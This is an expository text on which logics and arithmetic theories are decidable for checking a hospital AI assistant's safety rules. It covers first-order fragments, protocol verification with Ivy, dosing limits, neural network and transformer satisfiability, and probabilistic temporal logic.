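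A set of formulas can be decidable even without the finite model property. *Decidability Results for Fragments of First-Order Logic via a Symbolic Model Property* (Elad and Shoham, 2026) covers formulas with functions from one kind of object to the same kind, such as "supervisor of", which maps clinicians to clinicians. That kind must have an order, and the formulas must meet further restrictions. Some of these formulas have only infinite models, but every satisfiable one has a model with a finite description, for example in terms of whole numbers and addition. An algorithm can test a formula against such a description, so it can decide satisfiability by searching for a model and for a proof of inconsistency side by side.

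### Two variables

The two-variable fragment allows quantifiers in any order but only the variables x and y, which a sentence may reuse. It includes the privacy rule and the supervisor rule. By reusing x, it can also require that every clinician's supervisor has a supervisor:

∀x (Clinician(x) → ∃y (Supervises(y, x) ∧ ∃x Supervises(x, y)))

Dana Scott proved that the two-variable fragment of first-order logic is decidable when formulas don't use equality, and Michael Mortimer extended the result to formulas with equality in 1975. Every satisfiable formula in the fragment has a finite model whose size is at most exponential in the length of the formula, and the satisfiability problem is NExpTime-complete.

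The proof works because a two-variable sentence compares only two objects at a time. If k yes-or-no facts describe each person individually, such as being a clinician or being on duty, there are at most 2ᵏ descriptions, and people who share one are largely interchangeable. The proof can therefore replace a large hospital with a smaller one that has a limited number of copies of each description. It divides the copies into three groups. People in group A find the supervisors they need in group B, people in B find theirs in C, and people in C find theirs in A, so no pair has to meet demands from both sides. The proof handles people with a unique description, such as the medical director, separately. The method fails for three variables because pairs that are each acceptable may not fit together as a triple.

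Delegation is an example of a rule that needs the third variable. If a consultant delegates authority to a registrar, who delegates it to a nurse, the hospital may want the nurse to count as the consultant's delegate:

∀x ∀y ∀z (Delegates(x, y) ∧ Delegates(y, z) → Delegates(x, z))

This property is transitivity, which two-variable logic cannot express. The sentence has only universal quantifiers, so it belongs to the Bernays–Schönfinkel class, but the supervisor rule does not belong to that class. A policy containing both rules therefore belongs to neither fragment. The three-variable fragment is undecidable, because it includes the ∀∃∀ sentences of Kahr, Moore and Wang, so allowing a third variable does not help.

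Logicians have tried building transitivity into the logic instead, by requiring certain predicates to always stand for transitive relations. *On the satisfiability problem for fragments of two-variable logic* (Szwast and Tendera, 2018) collects the results for two-variable logic in a table. The table also covers equivalence relations, such as "works on the same ward as" when everyone has exactly one ward, and linear orders, which rank everyone in a single line.

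| Declared property | One such relation | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transitive | Decidable for finite models; open in 2018 for all models | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Linear order | Decidable | Decidable for finite models; open in 2018 for all models | Undecidable |
| Equivalence | Decidable | Decidable | Undecidable |

Because a hospital has finitely many people, its two-variable rules are decidable if delegation is the only transitive relation, though the known method may take triply exponential time. If seniority is transitive too, no algorithm can decide every set of two-variable rules about the two relations. The case of one transitive relation is still open when the number of people isn't assumed to be finite. Szwast and Tendera announced in 2013 that it was decidable, then found an error in a lemma and withdrew the claim for the full logic.

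### Guards

The guarded fragment, which Andréka, van Benthem and Németi introduced, allows any number of variables but restricts what quantifiers range over. Each quantifier needs a guard, a single atomic fact that mentions all the free variables of the formula it governs. In the privacy rule, Shows(x, y) is the guard. A handover rule can have three variables because one fact links all three:

∀x ∀y ∀z (HandsOver(x, y, z) → HasRead(z, y))

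Whenever x hands patient y over to z, z must have read y's notes. The supervisor rule also has a guarded version, in which Supervises(y, x) guards "there is".

Guarded sentences relate only people who occur together in some fact. If Dr Lee needs a supervisor, we can therefore invent a new person with no other ties, then another to supervise that person, and the model grows like a tree. Ignoring names, such a tree contains only finitely many kinds of small group. An algorithm can check whether some collection of these kinds provides every addition that its groups require. Deciding satisfiability takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, or exponential time if the number of places in a predicate has a fixed limit.

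The tree may be infinite, but Erich Grädel proved that every satisfiable guarded sentence also has a finite model. *Random Models and the Guarded Fragment* (Fiuk, 2026) gives a new proof that uses random constructions and yields models of at most doubly exponential size.

The fragment cannot express a rule about people whom no fact yet connects. A hospital might require that any nurse can open any patient's emergency summary:

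∀x ∀y (Nurse(x) ∧ Patient(y) → CanOpen(x, y))

Neither Nurse(x) nor Patient(y) can serve as the guard, because each contains only one of the two variables. Both of the other fragments include this rule. Transitivity fails similarly, because no single fact in the delegation rule contains x, y and z. *Guarded Fragments Meet Dynamic Logic* (2025) notes that this is why logics with transitive relations cannot be translated directly into the guarded fragment.

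Declaring relations transitive gives mixed results here as well. *Finite Satisfiability of the Two-Variable Guarded Fragment with Transitive Guards* (2016) reports that even with both restrictions, guards and two variables, two transitive relations make the logic undecidable. The exception is a logic where transitive relations occur only as guards. The hospital could then require that everyone to whom anyone has delegated authority has had training:

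∀x ∀y (Delegates(x, y) → Trained(y))

The hospital's specification could not include the rule that the assistant accepts instructions from y on behalf of x only if x has delegated authority to y, because "delegates" would then appear in the conclusion instead of the guard. The hospital probably wants this rule most. The specification can include it if delegation is the only transitive relation.

Kieroński and colleagues combine the two fragments by requiring guards only for formulas with three or more free variables. Their triguarded fragment includes the supervisor, handover and emergency rules together. It is decidable and has the finite model property when use of the equals sign is restricted, but unrestricted equality makes it undecidable. The restriction affects rules that require two different people to approve an action, since "different" means "not equal".

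### Redesigning a protocol to fit

Engineers who verify computer networks face the same choice, because they want proofs that hold for any number of machines. Padon, McMillan and colleagues introduced a tool in *Ivy* (2016) that keeps its checks within an extension of the Bernays–Schönfinkel class. The user describes the system and proposes an inductive invariant, a statement that is true at the start, remains true after every step and implies the safety rule. Ivy then searches for a step that breaks the invariant. This check always finishes, with either a proof or a finite counterexample, which Ivy draws as a graph. The user must still find the invariant. Ivy's modelling language can express any computation, so no algorithm could find an adequate invariant for every safe system.

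One example was a protocol that machines in a ring use to elect a leader. The first model omitted the assumption that every machine has a unique identifier, and Ivy found a run in which two machines with the same identifier both became leader. Once the model included that assumption, the user worked with Ivy to find an invariant that proves a ring of any size has at most one leader.

The extension allows some sentences of the form "for every A there is a B". Each such sentence gives an arrow from A to B, as does each function that takes an A to a B. If the arrows form no cycle, the constants and functions generate only finitely many objects, and the small-model argument still works. "Every patient has a doctor" creates no cycle if patients and doctors are separate kinds of object and no arrow leads back from doctors to patients. The supervisor rule gives an arrow from clinicians to clinicians,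 which is a cycle.

In *Paxos Made EPR*, Padon, Losa and colleagues (2017) applied the method to Paxos, a family of protocols that let computers agree on a value even if messages are lost or machines stop. The safety rule is that no two machines decide on different values. Paxos works in numbered rounds, and the usual proof depends on whether a machine has left a round, meaning that there is a later round it has joined. That gives an arrow from rounds to rounds. They added a relation, "has left", which is updated in the model whenever a machine joins a later round, and used it in the proof wherever "there is a later round" had appeared. A second new relation, "has joined", removed the remaining cycles.

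The check then finished but returned a counterexample, in which "has joined" was true of a machine that had never sent the join message. No run of Paxos reaches such a state, but the rewritten formulas no longer excluded it. The model passed after the engineers changed it to consult past votes directly instead of the messages reporting them. They also had the tool check that the two versions were equivalent.

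The main check for each of six Paxos variants took between one and five seconds on average on a laptop, but the solver never finished on the original versions. Even when the engineers limited the original version of basic Paxos to two values and sixteen rounds, nine runs out of ten exceeded five minutes.

Most of the effort required human ingenuity. A person had to choose the new relations, rewrite the model and supply the invariants, although the same two relations served for nearly all the variants. For one variant, Stoppable Paxos, the engineers could not fit the published rule for proposing commands into the class. They changed the protocol as well as its description, replacing the rule with one that allows more behaviour, and proved the new version safe.

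The early work also covered only designs, not running code. Taube, Losa and colleagues, who include several of Ivy's creators, called the restrictions "a major limitation" for this reason in *Modularity for Decidability of Deductive Verification with Applications to Distributed Systems* (2018). They addressed this by splitting a proof into modules, each in its own decidable fragment. One module uses arithmetic to prove that any two majorities share a member, and the others assume that fact without doing any arithmetic. This let them verify working implementations of two protocols, Multi-Paxos and Raft.

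Verification can sometimes succeed outside a decidable fragment. *A case study on parametric verification of failure detectors* (2021) describes specifications outside Ivy's decidable theories, but Ivy still proved most of the invariants without extra help. Learning Ivy and completing the proofs took about four weeks. However, outside a decidable fragment, the user cannot count on getting a counterexample when an invariant is wrong.

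The hospital could treat its supervisor rule in the same way. It would add a predicate HasSupervisor, have the staff system update it with every appointment, and require ∀x (Clinician(x) → HasSupervisor(x)), which has no "there is". The risk is then that the update code is wrong. The automatic updates in the Paxos work cover only relations that grow, such as a record of messages sent, but HasSupervisor can also shrink, because supervisors resign. If nobody updates the predicate when a supervisor leaves, the rule will still pass the check even though a clinician has no supervisor.

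### All plans and all properties

The quantifiers so far range over individual objects. Second-order logic also quantifies over sets, relations and functions. Its validity problem is not even semi-decidable, because a second-order sentence can describe the whole numbers exactly. An algorithm that confirmed every valid sentence could therefore list all the truths of arithmetic, which Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out.

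Delegation seems to need this logic if the hospital wants to count only authority that someone actually passed on. First-order rules can require that "has authority from" include every direct delegation and be transitive, but a relation that gives everyone authority from everyone also meets these requirements. To exclude it, the rules must specify the smallest such relation, the one contained in every relation that meets the requirements. That definition is second-order because it quantifies over relations. For a given roster, a program can follow the chains of delegation. The difficulty remains when the hospital wants to know what its rules imply for all rosters, and Szwast and Tendera note that few decidable logics can express such chains.

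Other rules quantify over properties or plans. "Treat two patients alike unless they differ in some medically relevant property" becomes first-order once the hospital lists the relevant properties. "Never follow a plan if another possible plan would do less harm" becomes first-order if there is a fixed list of plans. Without such a list, the rule quantifies over all functions from situations to actions, since each one is a possible plan.

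One workaround treats sets and functions as objects. For Paxos, Padon and colleagues added objects called quorums, each standing for a set of more than half of the machines, and a relation "is a member of". One axiom states that any two quorums share a member, which is the property the proof required. The hospital could likewise treat plans as objects, with a relation for which action a plan prescribes in which situation. Anything it proves from true axioms holds for real plans. Some true rules will have no proof, because the axioms may not guarantee the existence of a plan that the proof needs. This was not a problem in practice for the Paxos engineers.

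Monadic second-order logic, which quantifies over sets of objects but not over relations or functions, is decidable on some fixed structures. Elad and Shoham mention the two classic cases, an endless line and an endless branching tree, where automata can represent the infinite models. If the line is time and the assistant has a finite list of possible actions, a schedule is one set of instants for each action, marking when the assistant takes it. The hospital can then require that for every schedule the assistant might follow, there is a schedule by which a nurse switches it off.

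On a line, however, the nurse's schedule may depend on what the assistant does later, which the nurse cannot know. A tree avoids this by giving each possible history its own branch, so that the nurse's choice at any point depends only on the past. No fixed number of nested exponentials bounds the worst-case running time. This logic can express the rule about switching the assistant off, but not the privacy rule for hospitals of every size, because sets of instants cannot record who treats whom among an unlimited number of people.

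## Arithmetic: limits, totals and physical quantities

Some safety rules need numbers as well as quantifiers. The usual adult limit for paracetamol, which damages the liver in large amounts, is 4,000 mg in 24 hours. The hospital's assistant passes on instructions about care, so it should never pass on one that takes a patient over that limit. If the record lists six doses in milligrams, the rule is

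d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + d₄ + d₅ + d₆ ≤ 4000

A program checks one patient's record by adding six numbers. To determine whether the rule conflicts with the hospital's other rules, an algorithm must account for every possible set of doses, and there are infinitely many. It can do this because the rule is linear, meaning that it only adds unknowns or multiplies them by fixed numbers.

### Eliminating a variable

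Suppose a single dose must be at least 500 mg, since less would not relieve pain, and at most 1,000 mg. For a patient who has already had p mg, a permitted dose x exists if

∃x (500 ≤ x ∧ x ≤ 1000 ∧ x ≤ 4000 − p)

Such a number exists exactly when every lower bound is less than or equal to every upper bound. We can therefore drop x and write 500 ≤ 1000 ∧ 500 ≤ 4000 − p, which simplifies to p ≤ 3500.

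Another rule might require the assistant to offer a dose to every patient in pain who has had no more than 4,000 mg. The rules conflict if some p satisfies 3500 < p ≤ 4000. Eliminating p leaves 3500 < 4000, which is true, so for some patients the assistant cannot obey every rule. The same method works for any formula of linear real arithmetic, which joins linear comparisons with "and", "or", "not" and quantifiers. "For every x, A is true" is treated as "there is no x for which A is false". Each step removes one variable, until only fixed numbers remain for a program to compare.

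A requirement that can be met with fractions may be impossible to meet with whole numbers. If a patient needs between 400 and 500 mg and the ward has only 300 mg tablets, one and a half tablets would do, but no whole number of tablets will. Mojżesz Presburger proved in 1929 that the arithmetic of whole numbers with addition, now called Presburger arithmetic, is decidable. Eliminating a quantifier in this arithmetic requires keeping track of remainders. For whole numbers L and U, a multiple of 300 lies between them exactly when one of the numbers L, L + 1, …, L + 299 is a multiple of 300 and is at most U. This finite list of cases replaces the quantifier.

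In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) proves that linear real arithmetic is decidable. The proof uses automata that read the digits of all the numbers in parallel. The method extends to formulas that mix real and whole numbers, such as volumes in millilitres and counts of tablets. Deciding formulas with alternating quantifiers can be very slow, but the problem is NP-complete for formulas of linear real arithmetic in which every quantifier is "there is".

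### Multiplying unknown quantities

Doctors often prescribe by body weight. For one patient the weight is a fixed number, so the rule remains linear. A rule for all patients multiplies two unknowns, the dose per kilogram r and the weight w:

r × w ≤ 1000

Arithmetic over the whole numbers becomes undecidable once formulas can multiply unknowns as well as add them. Gödel showed how to encode a list of whole numbers, of any length, as one whole number, so that formulas with only addition and multiplication can recover the entries. Since a run of a program is a list of states, a formula can express that some number encodes a run of program M that ends in a stopping state. An algorithm that could decide whether any such formula is true would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that even for single polynomial equations, no algorithm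 can tell which ones have whole-number solutions.

Over the real numbers, formulas with addition and multiplication are decidable, as Alfred Tarski proved. His procedure also eliminates quantifiers. If the dose must be at least 10 mg per kilogram, a permitted dose exists for a patient of positive weight w when

∃r (r ≥ 10 ∧ r × w ≤ 1000)

which is equivalent to w ≤ 100. The rules therefore leave no permitted dose for anyone heavier than 100 kg.

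The reals are easier even though they include the whole numbers. Gödel's encoding works over the reals only if some formula separates the whole numbers from the other reals, and none does. A comparison between polynomials in one unknown can change between true and false only at the roots of a polynomial, and there are finitely many of these. Any formula about one unknown is therefore true on a finite collection of intervals and single points, so it cannot pick out the whole numbers, which are infinitely many separate points.

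Tarski's procedure was too slow to be practical. Bollig cites a later one by George Collins that takes doubly exponential time. Tarski's theorem also covers many rules about probabilities, because probabilities are real numbers.

A hospital that multiplies whole numbers, such as tablets per dose and doses per day, can often avoid the undecidable problem. If neither number exceeds 20, a program can check every combination. Alternatively, the hospital can try to prove the rule for all real numbers, which include whole numbers. This proof may fail even when the rule is true for all whole numbers, because the only counterexamples may involve fractions, such as one and a half tablets.

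### Decay and rhythm

Drugs leave the body gradually. In a simple model, a dose that raises the level in the blood by a contributes a · exp(−kt) after t hours, where exp(x) means eˣ and k is the patient's elimination rate. With a second dose four hours after the first, a limit of 20 mg per litre becomes

a · exp(−kt) + a · exp(−k(t − 4)) ≤ 20

for all times t from 4 onward. The hospital wants this to hold for every patient, so k is unknown as well, and the unknowns appear inside the exponential. Tarski asked whether real arithmetic remains decidable when the exponential function is added. Nobody knows.

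Berarducci and Gallinaro (2026), in *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field*, review progress towards deciding formulas with exponentials over the real numbers. Alex Wilkie proved that such a formula about one unknown is still true only on finitely many intervals and points, so these formulas cannot pick out the whole numbers either. The remaining difficulty is proving that two expressions are exactly equal. Computing them to more and more digits will eventually reveal any difference, but it can never prove that there is none.

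A conjecture by Stephen Schanuel would, if true, remove this difficulty. Take n numbers z₁, …, zₙ that are linearly independent over the rationals, meaning that a sum of rational multiples of them is zero only if every multiple is zero. The conjecture states that among the 2n numbers z₁, …, zₙ, exp(z₁), …, exp(zₙ), there are at least n that together satisfy no nontrivial polynomial equation with rational coefficients. Roughly, numbers and their exponentials satisfy no unexpected polynomial equations. Angus Macintyre and Wilkie proved that if the conjecture holds for the real numbers, real arithmetic with exponentials is decidable. They also proved that decidability is equivalent to a weaker form of the conjecture.

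Mathematicians widely believe the conjecture but expect a proof to be extremely hard. It was still open in November 2026, when D'Aquino and Eterović had to assume it to prove a result about the common zeros of exponential polynomials (*Revisiting the conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel*, 2026). One special case has been proved, as *Constant-Depth Rational-Weight GNNs and their Connection to Schanuel's Conjecture* (2026) points out. The Lindemann–Weierstrass theorem covers the case where z₁, …, zₙ are roots of polynomials with rational coefficients. If the hospital fixes the elimination rate and the times as fractions, this theorem is enough for a program to compare drug levels exactly.

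For unknown rates and times, Berarducci and Gallinaro provide a partial substitute. They list a few axioms for the exponential function and show that, if Schanuel's conjecture is true of the real numbers, these axioms prove or disprove every statement in the language. A program can then search for proofs of the dosing rule and its negation in parallel. Any answer it reaches is correct, because the axioms are true whether or not the conjecture is, but the guarantee that it will always reach one depends on the conjecture.

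Other quantities rise and fall, such as body temperature over the day, which a simple model gives as 37 + 0.5 · sin(πt/12), with t in hours. Adding the sine function to real arithmetic makes it undecidable, because sine is zero at infinitely many evenly spaced points. A formula can identify π as the number between 3 and 4 whose sine is zero. A number n is then whole exactly when sin(πn) = 0, so formulas can again encode runs of programs. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) cites an older proof of undecidability for real arithmetic with sine, exponentials and the constants π and log 2. If the model covers only one week, sine has finitely many zeros in that range and this encoding fails, but that alone does not make the formulas decidable.

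### Totals over any number of doses

The original rule has one variable for each of six doses. Limiting the total of any number of doses requires a logic that can express sums of unknown length. Baader and Lutz, in *Description Logic*, describe the effect of adding such sums to description logics, a family of mostly decidable languages for defining classes and relations. Their example is a process whose duration is the sum of the durations of any number of subprocesses. Similarly, the hospital would define a patient's intake as the sum of that patient's doses.

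Franz Baader and Ulrike Sattler proved that adding minimum, maximum and sum to a simple language of this kind makes satisfiability undecidable. For this result, the language needs only whole numbers with tests for equality and for being equal to 1, "and", comparisons of numbers, and statements that everything related to a given item belongs to a certain class.

These few ingredients are enough to define multiplication. If each of a patient's doses is assigned the number 1, these ones sum to the number of doses, n. If the smallest and largest doses are both required to equal m, every dose is m and the total is n × m. Definitions can therefore express polynomial equations over the whole numbers, and Matiyasevich proved that no algorithm can decide whether every such equation has a solution.

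Baader and Lutz describe two restrictions that restore decidability. One rules out statements about all related items, and the other allows only the very few "well-behaved" functions, such as minimum and maximum. Neither restriction suits a hospital that wants to limit both each dose and the total.

The hospital can instead limit the number of doses. If doses must be at least four hours apart, at most six fall within any 24 hours (counting the first instant but not the last), and the linear rule with six variables covers every case. Alternatively, the assistant can keep a running total T for each day, passing on a dose d only if T + d ≤ 4000 and then adding d to T. The condition T ≤ 4000 holds at the start of the day, when T = 0, and each dose preserves it, so linear arithmetic is enough to prove it for any number of doses. However, the total resets at midnight, so a patient could receive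 4,000 mg shortly before then and another 4,000 mg shortly after.

### Answers within a tolerance

When a rule concerns a physical quantity, an approximate answer may be good enough. In 2012 Sicun Gao, Jeremy Avigad and Edmund Clarke introduced delta-decidability, where the user chooses a tolerance δ and the procedure may err only on cases that close to the boundary. Suppose the hospital asks whether any dosing schedule takes the drug level above 20 mg per litre, with δ = 0.5. The procedure returns one of two answers:

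- No schedule takes the level above 20.
- Some schedule takes the level above 19.5.

Whichever answer it returns is true. If the highest possible level is 19.8, both are true and the procedure may return either.

Every unknown must have an upper and a lower bound. The procedure divides the possible values of the unknowns into boxes and calculates bounds on the drug level in each. It discards any box where the level cannot exceed 20, and keeps dividing the others until the bounds in each box are less than 0.5 apart. If a box remains, its upper bound is above 20, so every level in it is above 19.5. The procedure always finishes, because a continuous function varies little within a small enough box. It never tests whether two numbers are exactly equal, so it also works for exponentials, sine and other continuous functions that a program can approximate to any accuracy.

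For safety, the hospital should ask whether a violation exists. The procedure can then raise a false alarm near the limit but cannot miss a violation. If the hospital asked for a safe schedule instead, it might get one that exceeds the limit by up to 0.5, so it would need to lower the limit to compensate.

A dosing rule can accept a tolerance because medical limits usually include a safety margin and blood tests have errors too. A treatment that takes the level to exactly 20 could still trigger a false alarm however small the tolerance, so the hospital would have to lower the doses slightly. The privacy rule cannot accept any tolerance, because showing someone the wrong patient's record is a violation however similar the record numbers are. The method cannot prove that a rule will hold forever, because time also needs an upper bound.

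### Neural networks

Suppose a small neural network recommends a dose from a patient's age, weight and kidney function. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds them up and applies an activation function to the result. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Bollig translates a ReLU unit with inputs x₁, …, xₘ and output y into

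z = b + a₁x₁ + … + aₘxₘ ∧ ((z ≤ 0 ∧ y = 0) ∨ (z > 0 ∧ y = z))

Training has fixed the numbers a₁, …, aₘ and b, so the formula is linear. The formulas for all units, joined together, describe the whole network. An algorithm can therefore decide whether the network recommends more than 1,000 mg for any patient in a given range, even though the range contains infinitely many possible patients.

Finding a violation is NP-complete. Each unit is either in its zero part or in its positive part, so k units give up to 2ᵏ combinations. Within one combination the network is linear, and polynomial-time methods apply. The number of combinations is hard to avoid because ReLU units can imitate logic. If r₁, r₂ and r₃ are each 0 or 1, then

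1 − ReLU(1 − r₁ − r₂ − r₃)

is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise, which is the logical "or". A general method for checking networks can therefore also test propositional formulas for consistency.

Other activation functions, such as the sigmoid and tanh, contain exponentials. *Verisig* (2018) showed that a basic verification question for sigmoid networks is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true. Isac and colleagues proved that verification of networks that may use ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic function is decidable exactly when real arithmetic with exponentials is. An answer to Tarski's question would therefore also settle whether verification of these networks is decidable. They also report that, with a tolerance, deciding whether a network's output can reach a threshold is NP-complete for both sigmoid and ReLU networks.

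All these results require a rule about numbers. Bollig remarks that it would be extremely hard to write a rule for whether a picture shows a dog, and that anyone who could write one would probably not need a neural network.

### Transformers

Most modern language models are transformers. They read text of any length, and a mechanism called attention lets the calculation at one position use information from other positions. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies encoders, which read a text and output a verdict, and asks whether there is any text that a given encoder accepts. Suppose the hospital uses an encoder to approve messages and requires every drug name in an approved message to be followed by a dose. The encoder breaks this rule if it accepts some message where a dose is missing, so checking the rule is also a satisfiability question.

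Theorists usually idealise transformers by giving them exact numbers. Sälzer and colleagues also use "hard" attention, which considers only the positions with the highest score. They obtain these results:

| Setting | Does the encoder accept any text? |
|---|---|
| Exact numbers, hard attention | Undecidable |
| Number of bits grows with the logarithm of text length | Undecidable |
| Text length at most n | Decidable; for encoders as expressive as the idealised ones, NP-complete if cost is measured against n, NExpTime-complete if against the number of digits in n |
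| Fixed number of bits, repeating position codes | Decidable, within NExpTime |
| Fixed number of bits, any position codes | Decidable, NExpTime-hard |

Real computers store each number in a fixed number of bits. This limits how finely attention can distinguish positions in a long text, which has much the same effect as limiting the text's length. Decidability does not extend to all transformers that generate text. Sälzer and colleagues point out that models combining an encoder with a decoder are expressive enough to make almost every such question undecidable.

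In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) prove that any transformer where each attention step selects exactly one position is equivalent to a formula of linear temporal logic, though the formula may be exponentially longer. Whether such a transformer accepts at least one text is therefore decidable, but the problem is ExpSpace-complete, even with a fixed number of bits. The shortest accepted text can be doubly exponentially long in the size of the transformer, so testing short messages may miss every message that breaks a rule.

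The problem also arises in state space models, a different architecture that reads text one piece at a time and updates an internal state as it goes. *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (2025) proves that satisfiability for these models is undecidable in general, by a reduction from the halting problem for simple machines with counters.

A deployed assistant has a maximum text length, so checking it is decidable, but there are far too many possible inputs to try them all, as with the fixed-size networks of Melo and colleagues. For the dosing rule, the hospital can instead add a filter, like the one for the privacy rule, that blocks any instruction that would take the total above 4,000 mg. The assistant must then enter the dose as a number in a separate field, because the filter cannot calculate a total from an instruction like "finish the packet".

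## Probability and causal claims

A hospital can require that the probability of its assistant showing a record to the wrong person during a patient's stay be at most, for example, 0.001. It cannot promise that this will never happen, because a roster can be out of date and one visitor can be mistaken for another.

The simplest model for such a rule is a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from one to another. Suppose the chain has three states. In the state Working, the assistant handles one request about the patient. With probability 0.98 it then returns to Working for another request, with probability 0.01999 the patient goes home (Discharged), and with probability 0.00001 the assistant shows the record to a stranger (Breach). The chain never leaves Discharged or Breach. Let x be the chance of ever reaching Breach from Working. The breach either happens at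 the next step or the chain is back in Working, where the chance is x again:

x = 0.00001 + 0.98x

This gives 0.02x = 0.00001, so x = 0.0005, which is half the limit. The assistant handles 50 requests per patient on average. If patients stayed five times as long, the chance of another request would be 0.996 and x would be 0.00001 / 0.004 = 0.0025. The assistant would break the rule even though it was just as reliable on each request.

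A larger chain has one unknown and one linear equation for each state, and a program can solve such a system in polynomial time.

### Checking a chain against a rule

Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) is the standard language for rules about Markov chains. It puts a probability limit on a temporal formula:

P(F Breach) ≤ 0.001

This is true in a state if the runs that start there reach Breach with probability at most 0.001. Limits can occur inside other limits. If F⁵ means "within five steps", the alarm rule might become

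P(G (Alarm → P(F⁵ NurseCalled) ≥ 0.99)) = 1

With probability 1, whenever an alarm sounds, the chance that the assistant calls a nurse within five steps is at least 0.99.

A program checks a nested formula from the inside out. It first marks the states where the inner limit is met, then treats the mark as a new letter when it checks the outer limit. *Real-time and Probabilistic Temporal Logics* (Konur, 2010) surveys the complexity of such checks. For PCTL, the time is polynomial in the size of the formula and of the chain. Probabilities therefore make model checking only slightly harder if the hospital has a finite chain that describes its assistant accurately.

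### Checking the rules against each other

The hospital may also want to know whether its probabilistic rules are consistent before anyone builds an assistant. Křetínský and Rotar (2018), in *The Satisfiability Problem for Unbounded Fragments of Probabilistic CTL*, mention this as a use for satisfiability, which here means that some Markov chain makes the formula true. For the same logic without probabilities, the problem is decidable because every satisfiable formula has a model of at most exponential size. PCTL lacks this property, as a short formula shows:

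P(G (¬Breach ∧ P(F Breach) > 0)) > 0

No finite Markov chain can satisfy a specification that requires a positive chance that no breach ever happens even though one always remains possible. With finitely many states, there is a smallest non-zero chance of a later breach, and a run that faces at least this chance forever will reach a breach with probability 1. In an infinite chain, the risk can keep shrinking. If it is 1/4 at the first step, 1/8 at the second and so on, the total risk is at most 1/2, so the assistant has at least an even chance of never causing a breach.

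Whether PCTL satisfiability is decidable was an open problem for almost 30 years. In *The General and Finite Satisfiability Problems for PCTL are Undecidable*, Chodil and Kučera (2024) proved that no algorithm can decide whether a PCTL formula has a model, even if only finite Markov chains are allowed as models. The proof simulates a type of machine that can carry out any computation with only two whole numbers as memory, each of which it can raise by one, lower by one or compare with zero.

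The main difficulty is to store a whole number in a state of a Markov chain. Let p be the probability that the next state satisfies some letter a. With one choice of constants, p = 1/2 stands for zero, 3/8 for one, 3/10 for two, and later numbers bring p ever closer to 1/4. To count down, the formula requires that with probability exactly 13/16, either the next state lacks a or the state after it has a. If p′ is the average value of p among the next states that have a, this means

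1 − p + p × p′ = 13/16

For p = 3/10 the equation gives p′ = 3/8, and for p = 3/8 it gives p′ = 1/2, so the chain counts down from two to one to zero. An average of 1/2 could also come from a mixture of states with other values, so Chodil and Kučera track a second probability and use a geometric argument to exclude such mixtures. They also show that changing only two numerical constants in a single formula can force finite models of any size.

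The problem is still semi-decidable for finite chains. Whether a formula has a model with n states is a question about the transition probabilities, which are real numbers, so Tarski's theorem makes it decidable. A program that tries n = 1, 2, 3 and so on will therefore find a finite model if there is one.

When infinite chains are also allowed, the problem is "highly undecidable". Even a machine that could look up the answer to every halting problem could not decide it. Neither could a machine that could look up the answers to the halting problems of those machines, however many times this step is repeated. *The Satisfiability and Validity Problems for Probabilistic Computational Tree Logic* (Chodil and Kučera, 2025) shows that the problem remains highly undecidable even when F and G are the only temporal operators. It follows that no sound proof system can prove every PCTL formula that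 is true in all chains.

A search can sometimes confirm that a set of probabilistic safety rules is consistent, but no method always detects a conflict. A finite Markov chain that obeys all the rules proves that they are consistent, and a program can check such a chain in polynomial time. If the search finds no such chain with up to 50 states, the rules may conflict or may need a larger chain.

The hospital can set a maximum number of states in advance, which makes the question decidable, or it can use a restricted part of PCTL. If the only permitted limits are "= 0", "> 0", "= 1" and "< 1", checking satisfiability takes exponential time, but the limit of 0.001 is excluded. Another decidable fragment allows arbitrary limits but requires every rule to depend on a bounded number of steps. It can express the five-step deadline for a single alarm, but not a limit on ever causing a breach. Křetínský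 and Rotar found several decidable fragments with unbounded operators. In one, the whole formula is a single probability limit on G, and any formula with a finite model has a model with no more states than the formula's length. Chopoghloo, Heidarpoor and Pourmahdian (2024) proved in *Dynamic Probability Logic* that a related logic is decidable if its only temporal operator is "next". That logic can express "in three steps" but not "eventually".

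### Probabilities without time

If the rules don't mention time, conflicts become much easier to find. Suppose the hospital limits the chance of a breach (B) on any day to 0.001 and the chance of a delayed alarm (D) to 0.01. Does it follow that the chance of at least one of these failures is at most 0.02? It does if the two limits are inconsistent with P(B ∨ D) > 0.02. The truth table for B and D has four rows. Let p₁ be the probability that both happen, p₂ that only B happens, p₃ that only D happens and p₄ that neither does. The conditions are

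- p₁ + p₂ ≤ 0.001
- p₁ + p₃ ≤ 0.01
- p₁ + p₂ + p₃ > 0.02

where the four probabilities are at least 0 and sum to 1. Adding the first two lines gives 2p₁ + p₂ + p₃ ≤ 0.011, which contradicts the third. The overall limit therefore follows, whether or not the two failures tend to occur together.

Fagin, Halpern and Megiddo proved in *A logic for reasoning about probabilities* that satisfiability for linear inequalities like these is NP-complete, so it is no harder in the worst case than propositional satisfiability. With n letters there are 2ⁿ unknown probabilities, but if a system of k inequalities has a solution, it has one with at most k + 1 non-zero probabilities. A short list of truth-table rows and their probabilities is therefore enough to show that the rules are consistent.

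Rules about independence or conditional probability require multiplication. *Probing the Quantitative–Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* (Ibeling, Icard and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example. If the probability that A and B both occur is 1/2, and the probability of A given B equals the probability of B, then P(B)² = 1/2, so P(B) is 1/√2, which is irrational. Linear rules with rational constants have rational solutions if they have any. The paper shows that even languages with very little multiplication are complete for the existential theory of the reals, written ∃ℝ. This is the class of problems that amount to asking whether any real numbers satisfy given polynomial equations and inequalities. It lies between NP and PSpace, so the problems in it are decidable.

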